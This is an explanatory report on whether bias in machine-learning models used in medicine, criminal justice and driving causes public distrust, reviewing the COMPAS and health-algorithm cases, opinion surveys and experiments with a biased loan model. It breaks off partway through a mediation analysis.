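# Trust in machine-learning models where errors are costly, and the evidence that bias causes distrust

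## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns how to make predictions from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to read scans and identify patients who need extra care, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans*, count 1,016 medical devices with artificial intelligence (AI) that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by September 2024, and they call a lack of trust a persistent barrier to wider use. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, write that machine-learning systems can be unsafe and biased, "which erodes people's trust". Their examples include a program that recommended potentially fatal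 cancer treatments, which is a danger to any patient, and cancer-detection systems that perform worse for people of colour, which is a bias.

Together, such statements make the familiar argument that people distrust models in fields where errors are costly, and that bias is a main reason. The argument holds only if five things are true.

1. People's trust in the models is low.
2. The models are biased.
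3. People learn of the bias.
4. Their trust then falls.
5. They then use the models less, or stop agreeing to their use.

Evidence for one of these statements is not evidence for the next. An audit can show that a model is biased without anyone outside the audit learning of it. Sagona and colleagues point out that patients may never realise that an algorithm influenced their diagnosis, while clinicians handle its output directly. Perceived bias is the degree to which a person thinks a model is biased, and it may be high even when the model is fair, or absent when the model is biased.

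The words "a main reason" add to the chain a comparison with other reasons for distrust. Bias could lower trust and still matter less than the others. Sagona and colleagues mention that clinicians are uncertain who is liable when a model's advice does harm, and uneasy about software that records conversations with patients.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and warranted trust

Much of the research on trust in AI starts from a definition written for relations between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. By this definition, to trust a model is to be willing to be vulnerable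 to its decisions because of what one expects it to do. Mayer and colleagues distinguish this willingness from actually taking a risk. They also distinguish it from cooperation, which can occur without trust when people have no alternative, and from predictability. For example, an employee who knows that the boss always punishes people who bring bad news can predict the boss's behavior, but keeps quiet instead of trusting the boss with the news.

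Reliance means following or using a model's output, whether or not one claims to trust it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automatic systems, describes a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this sequence trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and many things can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019) instead adopts an older division of trust into a belief, a decision and an action, which would make reliance itself a form of trust.

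Acceptance means agreeing that a model may be used for a given decision, or preferring the model to a person. Those who rely on a model are often not those who accept its use or bear the consequences. For example, a judge relies on a risk score, the public may or may not accept its use, and the defendant bears the consequences without having a say.

Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so, and warns that nobody had yet validated a trust questionnaire for AI. Many teams adapt a scale written for automation, and it is unclear whether that scale measures trust and distrust as one attitude or two. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), some researchers write their own questions or cite no source for them, and single-question measures are usually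 less reliable than longer ones. Trust levels from two surveys are therefore hard to compare unless the wording matches.

Economists' trust games measure trust by what people choose instead of what they say. In the usual version, one player may hand money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver may return some of it or none, so the sum handed over indicates trust. Gaba and colleagues adapted the game to models, partly because behavioural and self-reported measures of trust correlate only weakly. Their participants saw the past returns of two investment models and chose one to invest with. In one pairing, the fair model had returned 50% to both men and women, while the biased model had returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Choosing the fair model therefore meant accepting a lower average return, a trade-off that a questionnaire does not impose. But the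 choice reflects preferences as well as trust, since someone may pick the biased model for the money, or avoid it on principle while fully expecting it to perform as before.

For reliance, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) proposes a measure from research on advice-taking called weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the model's estimate and gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

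Someone who first guesses 100, sees the model's answer of 200 and settles on 150 gives that answer a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its answer. Other studies record how often people agree with a model or delegate a task to it. Researchers commonly measure acceptance by having people choose between a model and a human, often in short written scenarios. Such choices can reveal algorithm aversion, which *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes as trusting an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate.

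Warranted trust is trust that matches how well and how fairly a model performs. Lee and See call this match calibration and give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. To measure warranted trust, a researcher needs facts about both the model and the person. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) finds that studies either compare a person's trust with the system's trustworthiness or use some measure of agreement between the two. If a model serves some people worse, they are right to trust it less when they find out, and a campaign to restore their trust would harm them.

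### What counts as bias

Bias is a systematic difference in a model's errors or outcomes between groups of people. Overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose two models each screen 100 people from group A and 100 from group B for a disease that 20 people in each group have. Both models make ten errors in each group.

| | Sick people found (of 20) | Sick people missed | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 80) | Accuracy |
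|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model, group A | 15 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Even model, group B | 15 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Biased model, group A | 18 | 2 | 8 | 90% |
| Biased model, group B | 12 | 8 | 2 | 90% |

The even model's mistakes fall equally on both groups. The biased model misses 10% of the sick people in group A and 40% of those in group B. It clears 74 people in group A, of whom 2 are sick, and 86 in group B, of whom 8 are sick, so members of group B have good reason to trust an all-clear less. But they have better reason than members of group A to trust an alarm, because 12 of the 14 people flagged in group B are sick, compared with 18 of the 26 in group A. Warranted trust in the same model can therefore differ between two people and between two of its answers.

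*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, a 2026 paper, sets out the main formal criteria for detecting such differences. Demographic parity requires that the model flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires that it find the same share of the people in each group who have the condition, and equalized odds also requires equal false alarm rates. The even model meets all three criteria and the biased model meets none. The criteria agree here because the disease is equally common in both invented groups. They can conflict when a condition is more common in one group than in the other.

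### Two documented cases

Such a conflict lay behind a public dispute in the United States over COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that estimates a defendant's risk of recidivism, or reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that the test classified defendants of both races correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica's tables give this some support, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. ProPublica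 answered that things look very different to the defendants, especially those wrongly marked as future criminals.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures follow from the same arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

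FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, the base rate p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. As long as the base rates differ and the score has the same PPV for both groups, no redesign can equalise both the false positive and false negative rates.

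Researchers disagree about what follows from this. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that this makes false positive rates a poor test of fairness. Chouldechova emphasizes that where a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates can put one group at a disadvantage even if the score meets other standards of fairness. The facts have held up fairly well. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that had inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. COMPAS was biased in the sense that its errors differed by race, but whether it was unfair depends on the criterion. A newspaper reader could therefore have read that it was biased or that it was even-handed, and either report could have been accurate.

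The second case, from health care, is less open to dispute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. When the researchers simulated removing this gap, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

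The program did not use race as an input. Its bias came from predicting the cost of a patient's care in the following year, which its makers used as a proxy for need. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to care, so even accurate predictions of cost understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. When the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic illness, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the first model and 26.7% with the second.

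Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias because they had the program's inputs and outputs, which outside researchers rarely get. Patients had no comparable way to discover it. Doctors saw many patients' scores and could depart from them, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients by score alone. The program was widely used and seriously biased, but there is no sign in these figures that the bias reduced anyone's reliance on it.

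### Why bias might cost more trust than random error

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceptions of the trusted party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, and they count fairness and consistency as part of it. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

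A random error, such as a wrong reading of a blurred scan, gives people reason to doubt only a model's ability. Bias gives members of the worse-served group reason to doubt the model's ability in their own case, and it may raise other doubts. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) gives discrimination on protected attributes, such as race or sex, as an example of what makes people question an AI system's integrity. According to the same study, doubts about benevolence are to be expected where a system seems to have a different goal from its users. The health-care program fits that description, since it forecast spending while the patients needed treatment.

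*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) instead places equal performance across groups under ability, which would make bias a special kind of inaccuracy. It is also doubtful how far benevolence applies to software. Mayer and colleagues were writing about trust in a party that seems to act with a will of its own, and *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* notes that technical systems may lack intentions. Sagona and colleagues accordingly hold that clinicians' trust in AI depends on consistent results rather than motives. But people can still judge the motives of the company that built a model or the hospital that bought it, and bias may lead them to doubt those motives.

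Experiments can distinguish these views. If people treat bias only as inaccuracy, a biased model should lose no more trust than an unbiased model with the same number of errors. If they also see bias as a failure of integrity, the biased model should lose more. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites earlier work on automation in which breaches of integrity reduced trust more than failures of competence, but treats it as an open question whether the same is true of two robot failures of equal size. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people must rely largely on what others tell them. Most of the public is in roughly that position with medical or judicial models, so news of bias might affect them more than a doctor who has used the model for years.

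### High-stakes and safety-critical settings

A setting is high-stakes if a wrong decision can make someone lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood. Safety-critical settings, such as medicine, driving and aviation, are the high-stakes settings where a failure can kill or injure someone. Much of the research on bias concerns lending and hiring, which are high-stakes but not safety-critical. The main experiment by Gaba and colleagues dealt with returns on investment, although their paper opens with cancer treatment and bail.

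Results from one setting may not hold in another. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as domain-specific, and the relative harm of different errors also varies by domain. A missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to a further test. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Someone who would reject a biased lending model on principle might still accept a biased cancer detector that finds more tumours than the available doctor, and we cannot tell from a study of loans whether they would.

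## Surveys of trust and of bias as a reason for distrust

Most people say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, while opinion on medical AI is divided. Survey researchers have measured both attitudes many times, but they have asked much less often why people hold them, and only a few have asked about bias.

### Trust in medical AI

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Hospital staff handed out questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, mainly in radiology departments, and patients chose whether to fill one in. When asked how much they trusted an AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis, 43.6% answered "much" or "very much". Most of the others chose "medium" (37.7% of all patients)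 rather than "little" or "very little" (18.6%).

The same patients gave quite different answers to neighbouring questions.

| What the researchers asked about | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting an AI for accurate information about one's diagnosis | 43.6% | 37.7% | 18.6% |
| Trusting a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision | 42.9% | 27.2% | 29.9% |
| Certified AI software diagnosing cancer | 54.6% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
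| Certified AI software analysing X-rays | 59.3% | 28.4% | 12.4% |
| Certified AI software giving doctors a second opinion | 68.0% | 22.9% | 9.1% |
| Going to hospitals and clinics that use AI | 71.4% | not offered | 28.6% |

Support was greater when the AI had an assisting role. Busch and colleagues also asked patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as a doctor. Even then, 72.9% wanted the doctor and AI to diagnose together with the doctor having the final say, 6.6% wanted doctors to work without AI, and 4.4% wanted the AI to work alone.

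Of patients who rated their health as very poor, 26.0% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 50.4% of those who rated it as very good. Busch and colleagues suggest that chronic illness may make people more pessimistic, or that these patients may have had more bad experiences of health care, such as misdiagnoses. Fewer than 200 patients rated their health as very poor. Neither the hospitals nor the patients were a random sample, so none of these percentages is an estimate for a national population.

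Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023, using a panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Their questions were about the institution behind the AI. Respondents rated, on a four-point scale from "not true" to "very true", whether they trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly and whether they trusted it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them. Nong and Platt counted the two lower answers as low trust, and found that 65.8% had low trust in their system to use AI responsibly and 57.7% had low trust in it to protect them from harm.

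These figures look much worse than those from the hospitals, but part of the difference may arise because the scale had no midpoint. People with middling trust had to choose one side. Respondents already had little trust in health care, averaging 5.38 on a general trust scale from 0 to 12.

Some evidence suggests that Americans have since become less welcoming. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 US adults, conducted from 16 to 20 January 2026. It found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, and 55% thought AI could make some health processes more efficient, down from 64%. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. If the 2024 sample was about as large, the margin for the change between them is roughly 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 10. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics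 officer, attributes the decline to the usual cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment with a new technology, which is plausible, but the poll did not test this.

In *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics*, Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2026) found little change in comfort with AI-led care. They surveyed 3,130 US adults in May 2023 and another 3,088 in November 2025 about generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images). The share who had heard "a lot" about it rose from 26.5% to 42.9%. Comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample) from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 2.1. Comfort with AI-led therapy was similarly steady, and the share who believed AI diagnoses better than clinicians rose by 4.0 points.

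The two results can both be right. Ohio State's baseline was 2024, so openness might have risen after May 2023 and then fallen back. The questions were different, and someone can be open to AI as one part of their care but still reject AI-led care. The surveys also sampled people differently. Rader and colleagues recruited people who had just finished an unrelated online survey and weighted the answers to match the census, while Ohio State's pollster used a probability-based panel.

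The average in the surveys by Rader and colleagues held steady, but responses shifted by party. Between 2023 and 2025, comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 9.0 points among Democrats and rose by 5.3 points among Republicans, who replaced Democrats as the more favourable group. The accuracy of medical AI does not obviously explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

### Trust in driverless cars

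Drivers are much less trusting. AAA, a US motoring organisation, interviewed more than 1,000 of them in January 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Only 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier. The rest were split, as in the hospital survey, with 61% afraid and 26% unsure, according to KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*. The share who were afraid had fallen from 66% in the previous survey. It had earlier risen from 63% to 73% after widely reported crashes in 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018).

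A larger and more recent survey had a similar result. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. It found that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between two taxis of equal cost and convenience. 85% chose the one with a human driver and 6% chose the driverless one. This measures acceptance more directly than a question about comfort, because it specifies the alternative and rules out price as a reason. But Britons may be unusually reluctant. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, covered driverless cars, buses, trains and metros. It found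 Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Distrust of driverless cars does not extend equally to other driverless vehicles. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on an annual survey of licensed drivers who knew at least something about vehicle automation. Over this period, drivers became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains, but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars. They also came to prefer partial automation, in which the car assists and the driver stays responsible. A general suspicion of machines would not produce this pattern. The decline in comfort with driverless cars also qualifies the small rise in AAA's own poll, which covered a single year and used a different question.

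People can trust the same car in one respect and not in another. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026. In the survey, 9% considered driverless cars such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport. But 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. The researchers add that residents may distrust the technology itself or doubt how other drivers will behave around it.

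The survey questions about medicine and driving differ too much to show that people trust AI more in medicine than on the road. Most of the medical questions still involve a doctor, while a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. When Busch and colleagues offered patients a diagnosis by AI alone, 4.4% preferred it, which is close to the 6% of Britons who would choose the driverless taxi. Much of the apparent gap between the two fields may therefore reflect whether a human remains in charge. These figures all concern medicine and transport, so they cannot show how far people trust models in courts or policing.

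### Stated trust and actual use

People can report low trust in a technology and still use it. In the Ohio State poll, 42% of respondents were open to AI in their care, but 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. At least 9% of all respondents, or more than one in six of those who had used AI this way, must therefore have done so without being open to AI in their care.

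These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the questions concern different systems. Someone who consults a chatbot at home chooses the program, decides what to tell it and can ignore the answer. A patient has no such control over software that a hospital has bought. Some people may also use a chatbot because they cannot see a doctor soon enough or afford one, which would indicate a lack of alternatives more than trust. Many of the uses in the poll were also modest, with 62% using AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care and 25% using it to compare treatments or help decide on one.

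The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI (2026), found a similar gap in a US survey that it commissioned from NORC. Three quarters of respondents used AI, but only 13% felt very comfortable with it. Just over half (51%) said AI lowered their trust in health care, while 12% said AI raised it. CHAI found only a modest relationship between trust and intentional use. It also found no clear sign of a group that regularly uses AI in health care while strongly distrusting it, so the typical mismatch is between regular use and lukewarm trust.

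Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs, even though 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. A small minority of people can account for many rides, which partly explains the difference. Only 5% of the adults in Pew's survey had ever ridden in a driverless car. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, 5% had used a driverless ride service in the previous year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft.

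In Pew's survey, only 5% of people who had never ridden in a driverless car expected to feel extremely or very comfortable in one, but 40% of the minority who had already taken a ride did. The ride may have reassured them, but it is also likely that people who were already comfortable were the ones who chose to ride. Pew's figures cannot be used to separate the two explanations. Most past riders still did not say they would be very comfortable, so having used a driverless car does not mean someone has great confidence in it.

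### Discrimination in care and distrust of AI

Of all these surveys, Nong and Platt's comes closest to connecting distrust of AI with unfair treatment. They asked respondents whether they had experienced discrimination while seeking health care, then used logistic regression to estimate how that experience related to trust, holding other characteristics constant. People who had experienced discrimination were less likely to trust their health system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66) and to prevent harm from AI (odds ratio 0.57).

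Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds in one group / odds in the other group

An odds ratio of 1 means that the groups do not differ, and a ratio below 1 means that the first group is less likely to give the answer in question. For example, suppose a person with no experience of discrimination has a 34.2% chance of trusting the system to use AI responsibly, which is the survey average. The odds are 0.342 / 0.658, or 0.52. Multiplying by 0.66 gives odds of 0.34 for an otherwise similar person who has experienced discrimination, which is a chance of about 26%. That person is about a quarter less likely to trust the system, not 34% less likely, as an odds ratio of 0.66 might suggest. The same calculation for protection from harm, starting from the average of 42.3%,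 gives about 29%.

Comparing this result with those for other characteristics in the same analysis helps show its relative size. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Characteristic | Trusts the system to use AI responsibly | Trusts the system to prevent harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| High general trust in the health system, compared with low | 4.29 (3.25–5.67) | 3.97 (3.06–5.16) |
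| Has experienced discrimination in care | 0.66 (0.48–0.92) | 0.57 (0.40–0.81) |
| Answered a factual question about medical AI correctly | 1.25 (0.91–1.70) | 1.19 (0.92–1.54) |
| Female, compared with male | 0.77 (0.62–0.96) | 0.95 (0.75–1.20) |
| Black, compared with white | 1.25 (0.91–1.74) | 1.37 (1.02–1.83) |
| Hispanic, compared with white | 1.28 (0.94–1.76) | 1.24 (0.90–1.73) |
| Asian, compared with white | 2.64 (1.46–4.78) | 1.46 (0.74–2.88) |
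| Household income above $75,000 | 0.71 (0.54–0.94) | 0.92 (0.67–1.26) |

People's views of AI in hospitals seem to depend largely on their general trust in the health system, which has by far the strongest association with trusting the system with AI. People with high general trust had more than four times the odds of trusting the system with AI compared with those with low trust. People without experience of discrimination had 1.5 times the odds of those with such experience (the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.66).

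The comparison may understate the role of discrimination. Someone whom a clinic has treated unfairly may lose trust in the whole health system, and distrust its AI as a result. Nong and Platt hold general trust constant, so their odds ratios leave out any such effect. The figures for Black and Hispanic respondents also compare people with the same general trust and the same answer about discrimination, so they do not show that these groups trust AI in health care as much as white respondents do overall. The high figure for Asian respondents comes from only 53 people.

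A larger problem with using this result as evidence about biased models is that respondents reported discrimination they had experienced while seeking care, and they did not say whether software was involved. Nong and Platt did not ask whether respondents thought AI was biased. The result fits the idea that people who have been treated unfairly expect the same from a hospital's new tools. It fits equally well with a general wariness of an institution that has treated them badly, in which case they would distrust an unbiased model just as much.

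### The reasons people give

When researchers ask about bias, it is rarely the main worry. Respondents to the CHAI survey were more concerned that someone would sell their health data than that an algorithm would be biased, and 12% had never considered AI bias. AI applications in insurance were among the least trusted, and trust in them stayed at around 28% even when a clinician would review the result.

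*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that fits the argument about bias even less well. Of the 203 US adults surveyed, 92.6% preferred a human professional to an algorithm for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and 87.9% did for the decision to discharge a patient. Yet most respondents, about 70% judging by the test statistic, thought the human was more likely than the algorithm to make culturally biased decisions. If that estimate is right, at least 60% of respondents preferred the human for emergency decisions while believing that the human was more prone to bias.

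Those people cannot be rejecting the algorithm because they believe it is more biased than doctors. Rojahn and colleagues suggest that familiarity with and loyalty to doctors outweigh the concern about bias, or that the answers reflect algorithm aversion. The survey is limited evidence because it is small, it dates from March 2021, before ChatGPT made most people familiar with AI, and the three questions described here each allowed only two answers. Someone who thinks doctors are more biased may still think an algorithm is too biased to use.

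Respondents in transport surveys mostly name concerns other than bias. Malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation in the AAA Foundation's surveys. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that people in Britain most fear that driverless cars will cause job losses. In a University of California San Diego analysis of answers that 4,631 Americans gave Pew in late 2021, most respondents worried about job losses, and many thought that driverless cars could worsen income inequality (HealthDay, 2026). The concern about inequality is about fairness but not about bias in a model, because it would remain even if the cars were equally safe for everyone.

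These lists of worries depend on what the researchers asked about. Busch and colleagues asked patients about four concerns. About 62% were concerned that AI would reduce contact between doctors and patients, and the same share were concerned that it could replace doctors. Fewer were concerned that it would raise costs (57.4%) or compromise their personal data (53.2%). Bias was not one of the four, so the survey does not show how it would have ranked.

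The same omission appears in the wider literature. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 papers from 2022 to 2024 on public trust in medical AI and categorizes the reasons they report for trust and distrust. Accuracy, reliability and usefulness came up in ten papers, and the lack of a human touch in six. Algorithmic bias shares a category with privacy, data handling and fear of harm, which together came up in four papers. In two other papers, fairness was a reason to trust AI, because people expected it to be more impartial than a human.

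Godinho Nascimento and colleagues count bias among the concerns that shape public trust. But they point out that none of the 41 papers they reviewed had investigated how trust is affected by the harm biased AI may do to racialised and other marginalised groups. The low count for bias therefore reflects researchers' choice of questions as much as public opinion. Only 20 of the papers defined trust.

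Rader and colleagues are an exception, since they asked in both years whether AI was better at avoiding bias. The share who thought so fell by only 1.3 percentage points overall, but within groups, opinions on bias and comfort with AI-led care tended to change together.

| Change from 2023 to 2025, in percentage points | AI is better at avoiding bias | Comfortable with AI-led primary care | AI is better at diagnosis |
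|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −10.1 | −9.0 | −0.1 |
| Republicans | +7.1 | +5.3 | +10.3 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander respondents | −20.4 | −13.8 | −5.2 |

Adults under 35 followed the same pattern, falling 7.0 points on bias and 8.4 points on comfort. Democrats' opinion of AI's diagnostic skill did not change, so a growing suspicion of bias could explain their declining comfort more easily than a loss of faith in its competence. This is probably the best support that the surveys offer for the argument, but it is still weak. The figures for Asian and Pacific Islander respondents are very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the change on bias from −34.6 to −6.3. Democrats may also have come to like AI less for political reasons, then become more critical of it on several questions at once.

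### Why a correlation cannot settle the cause

Even a large, precise survey in which people who suspected AI of bias also trusted it less would not show what caused the link. Suspecting bias might lower trust, but people who already distrust AI may be more willing to believe it is biased. Something else may also cause both.

To illustrate this last possibility, suppose that half of 1,000 people have low trust in health care and half have high trust. Those with low trust are more likely to suspect that medical AI is biased, and less likely to trust it. But within each half, people who suspect bias trust medical AI as much as those who don't.

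| | Suspect bias | Of whom trust AI | Do not suspect bias | Of whom trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust in health care | 300 | 60 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| High trust in health care | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 280 (47%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would find that 30% of those who suspect bias trust AI, compared with 47% of the others. The odds ratio is 0.49, a stronger association than either of those Nong and Platt found for discrimination, even though suspicion of bias has no effect on trust in this example.

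Comparing people with equal trust in health care would expose the error here, and Nong and Platt made this kind of adjustment. But they divided general trust only into high and low, and within each category, people who have experienced discrimination may still be less trusting than the others. Researchers also cannot adjust for things the survey did not measure, such as a pessimistic temperament or the news a person follows. The same analysis can also adjust too much, because if discrimination lowers trust in the health system, adjusting for that trust removes part of the effect being studied.

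Knowing which attitude came first would help show whether one caused the other, but Nong and Platt cannot tell because they surveyed people only once, a limitation they acknowledge. Rader and colleagues surveyed the public twice but with different people each time, so their data show how groups changed but not whether the individuals who became suspicious of bias were the ones who became less comfortable.

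Asking people for their reasons does not avoid the problem either. People may misjudge how much a particular worry influences them. More importantly, the argument concerns what happens when people discover bias, and most respondents have probably never learned that a model used on them was biased. If they rank bias low among their concerns, they may not care about it or may not have heard of it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to randomly assign people to see either a biased or an unbiased model and compare how much each group trusts the model it saw.

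## Experiments that show people a biased model

Several teams have randomly assigned people to see either a biased model or a fair one. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in politics, temperament and general trust in institutions. If one group then trusts its model less, the cause is either what the researchers showed it or chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Most of these experiments find that visible bias lowers trust, but their models mainly make decisions about loans, investments and jobs.

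### A loan model that favours men

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people a model's recommendations on whether to give applicants a loan. They ran eleven online surveys of about 75 people each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The model used five facts about each applicant: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In the census data behind it, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan, so the model learned to favour men.

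Every participant saw the same seven scenarios. Three were about men, three were about women, and one was about a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The model approved one of that pair and refused the other.

Each decision came with a chart that explained it, and the first six surveys differed only in the type of chart. Four types (LIME, ELI5 and two versions of SHAP) show how strongly each fact pushed the model towards approval or refusal. The fifth, the CP profile, graphs how the model's output would change if each fact alone changed, and readers have to work out which facts matter most. The sixth, Anchors, gives if-then rules.

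After each scenario, participants answered factual questions about the decision, such as which feature had the most influence on it. They also answered questions about the model's fairness and their trust in it. These are the average total scores:

| Chart | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
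| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profile | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the last two charts least, saw the least bias in them and trusted the model most. Participants who understood the charts better tended to trust the model less, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.28 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

### How mediation analysis works

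Kaufman and colleagues suspected that people who understood the model trusted it less because they noticed its bias. Mediation analysis is a way to examine such a suspicion. It divides the relationship between two things into a part that runs through a third, called the mediator, and a part that does not. Here the mediator is perceived bias, and the analysis fits two equations:

perceived bias = a × understanding + constant

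trust = b × perceived bias + c × understanding + constant

The estimate for a was 0.27, so each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias. The estimate for b was −2.35, so each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust among people who understood the model equally well. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

a × b = 0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63

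The direct effect of understanding on trust, c, was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who saw the same amount of bias, those who understood the model better trusted it about as much as those who understood it less.

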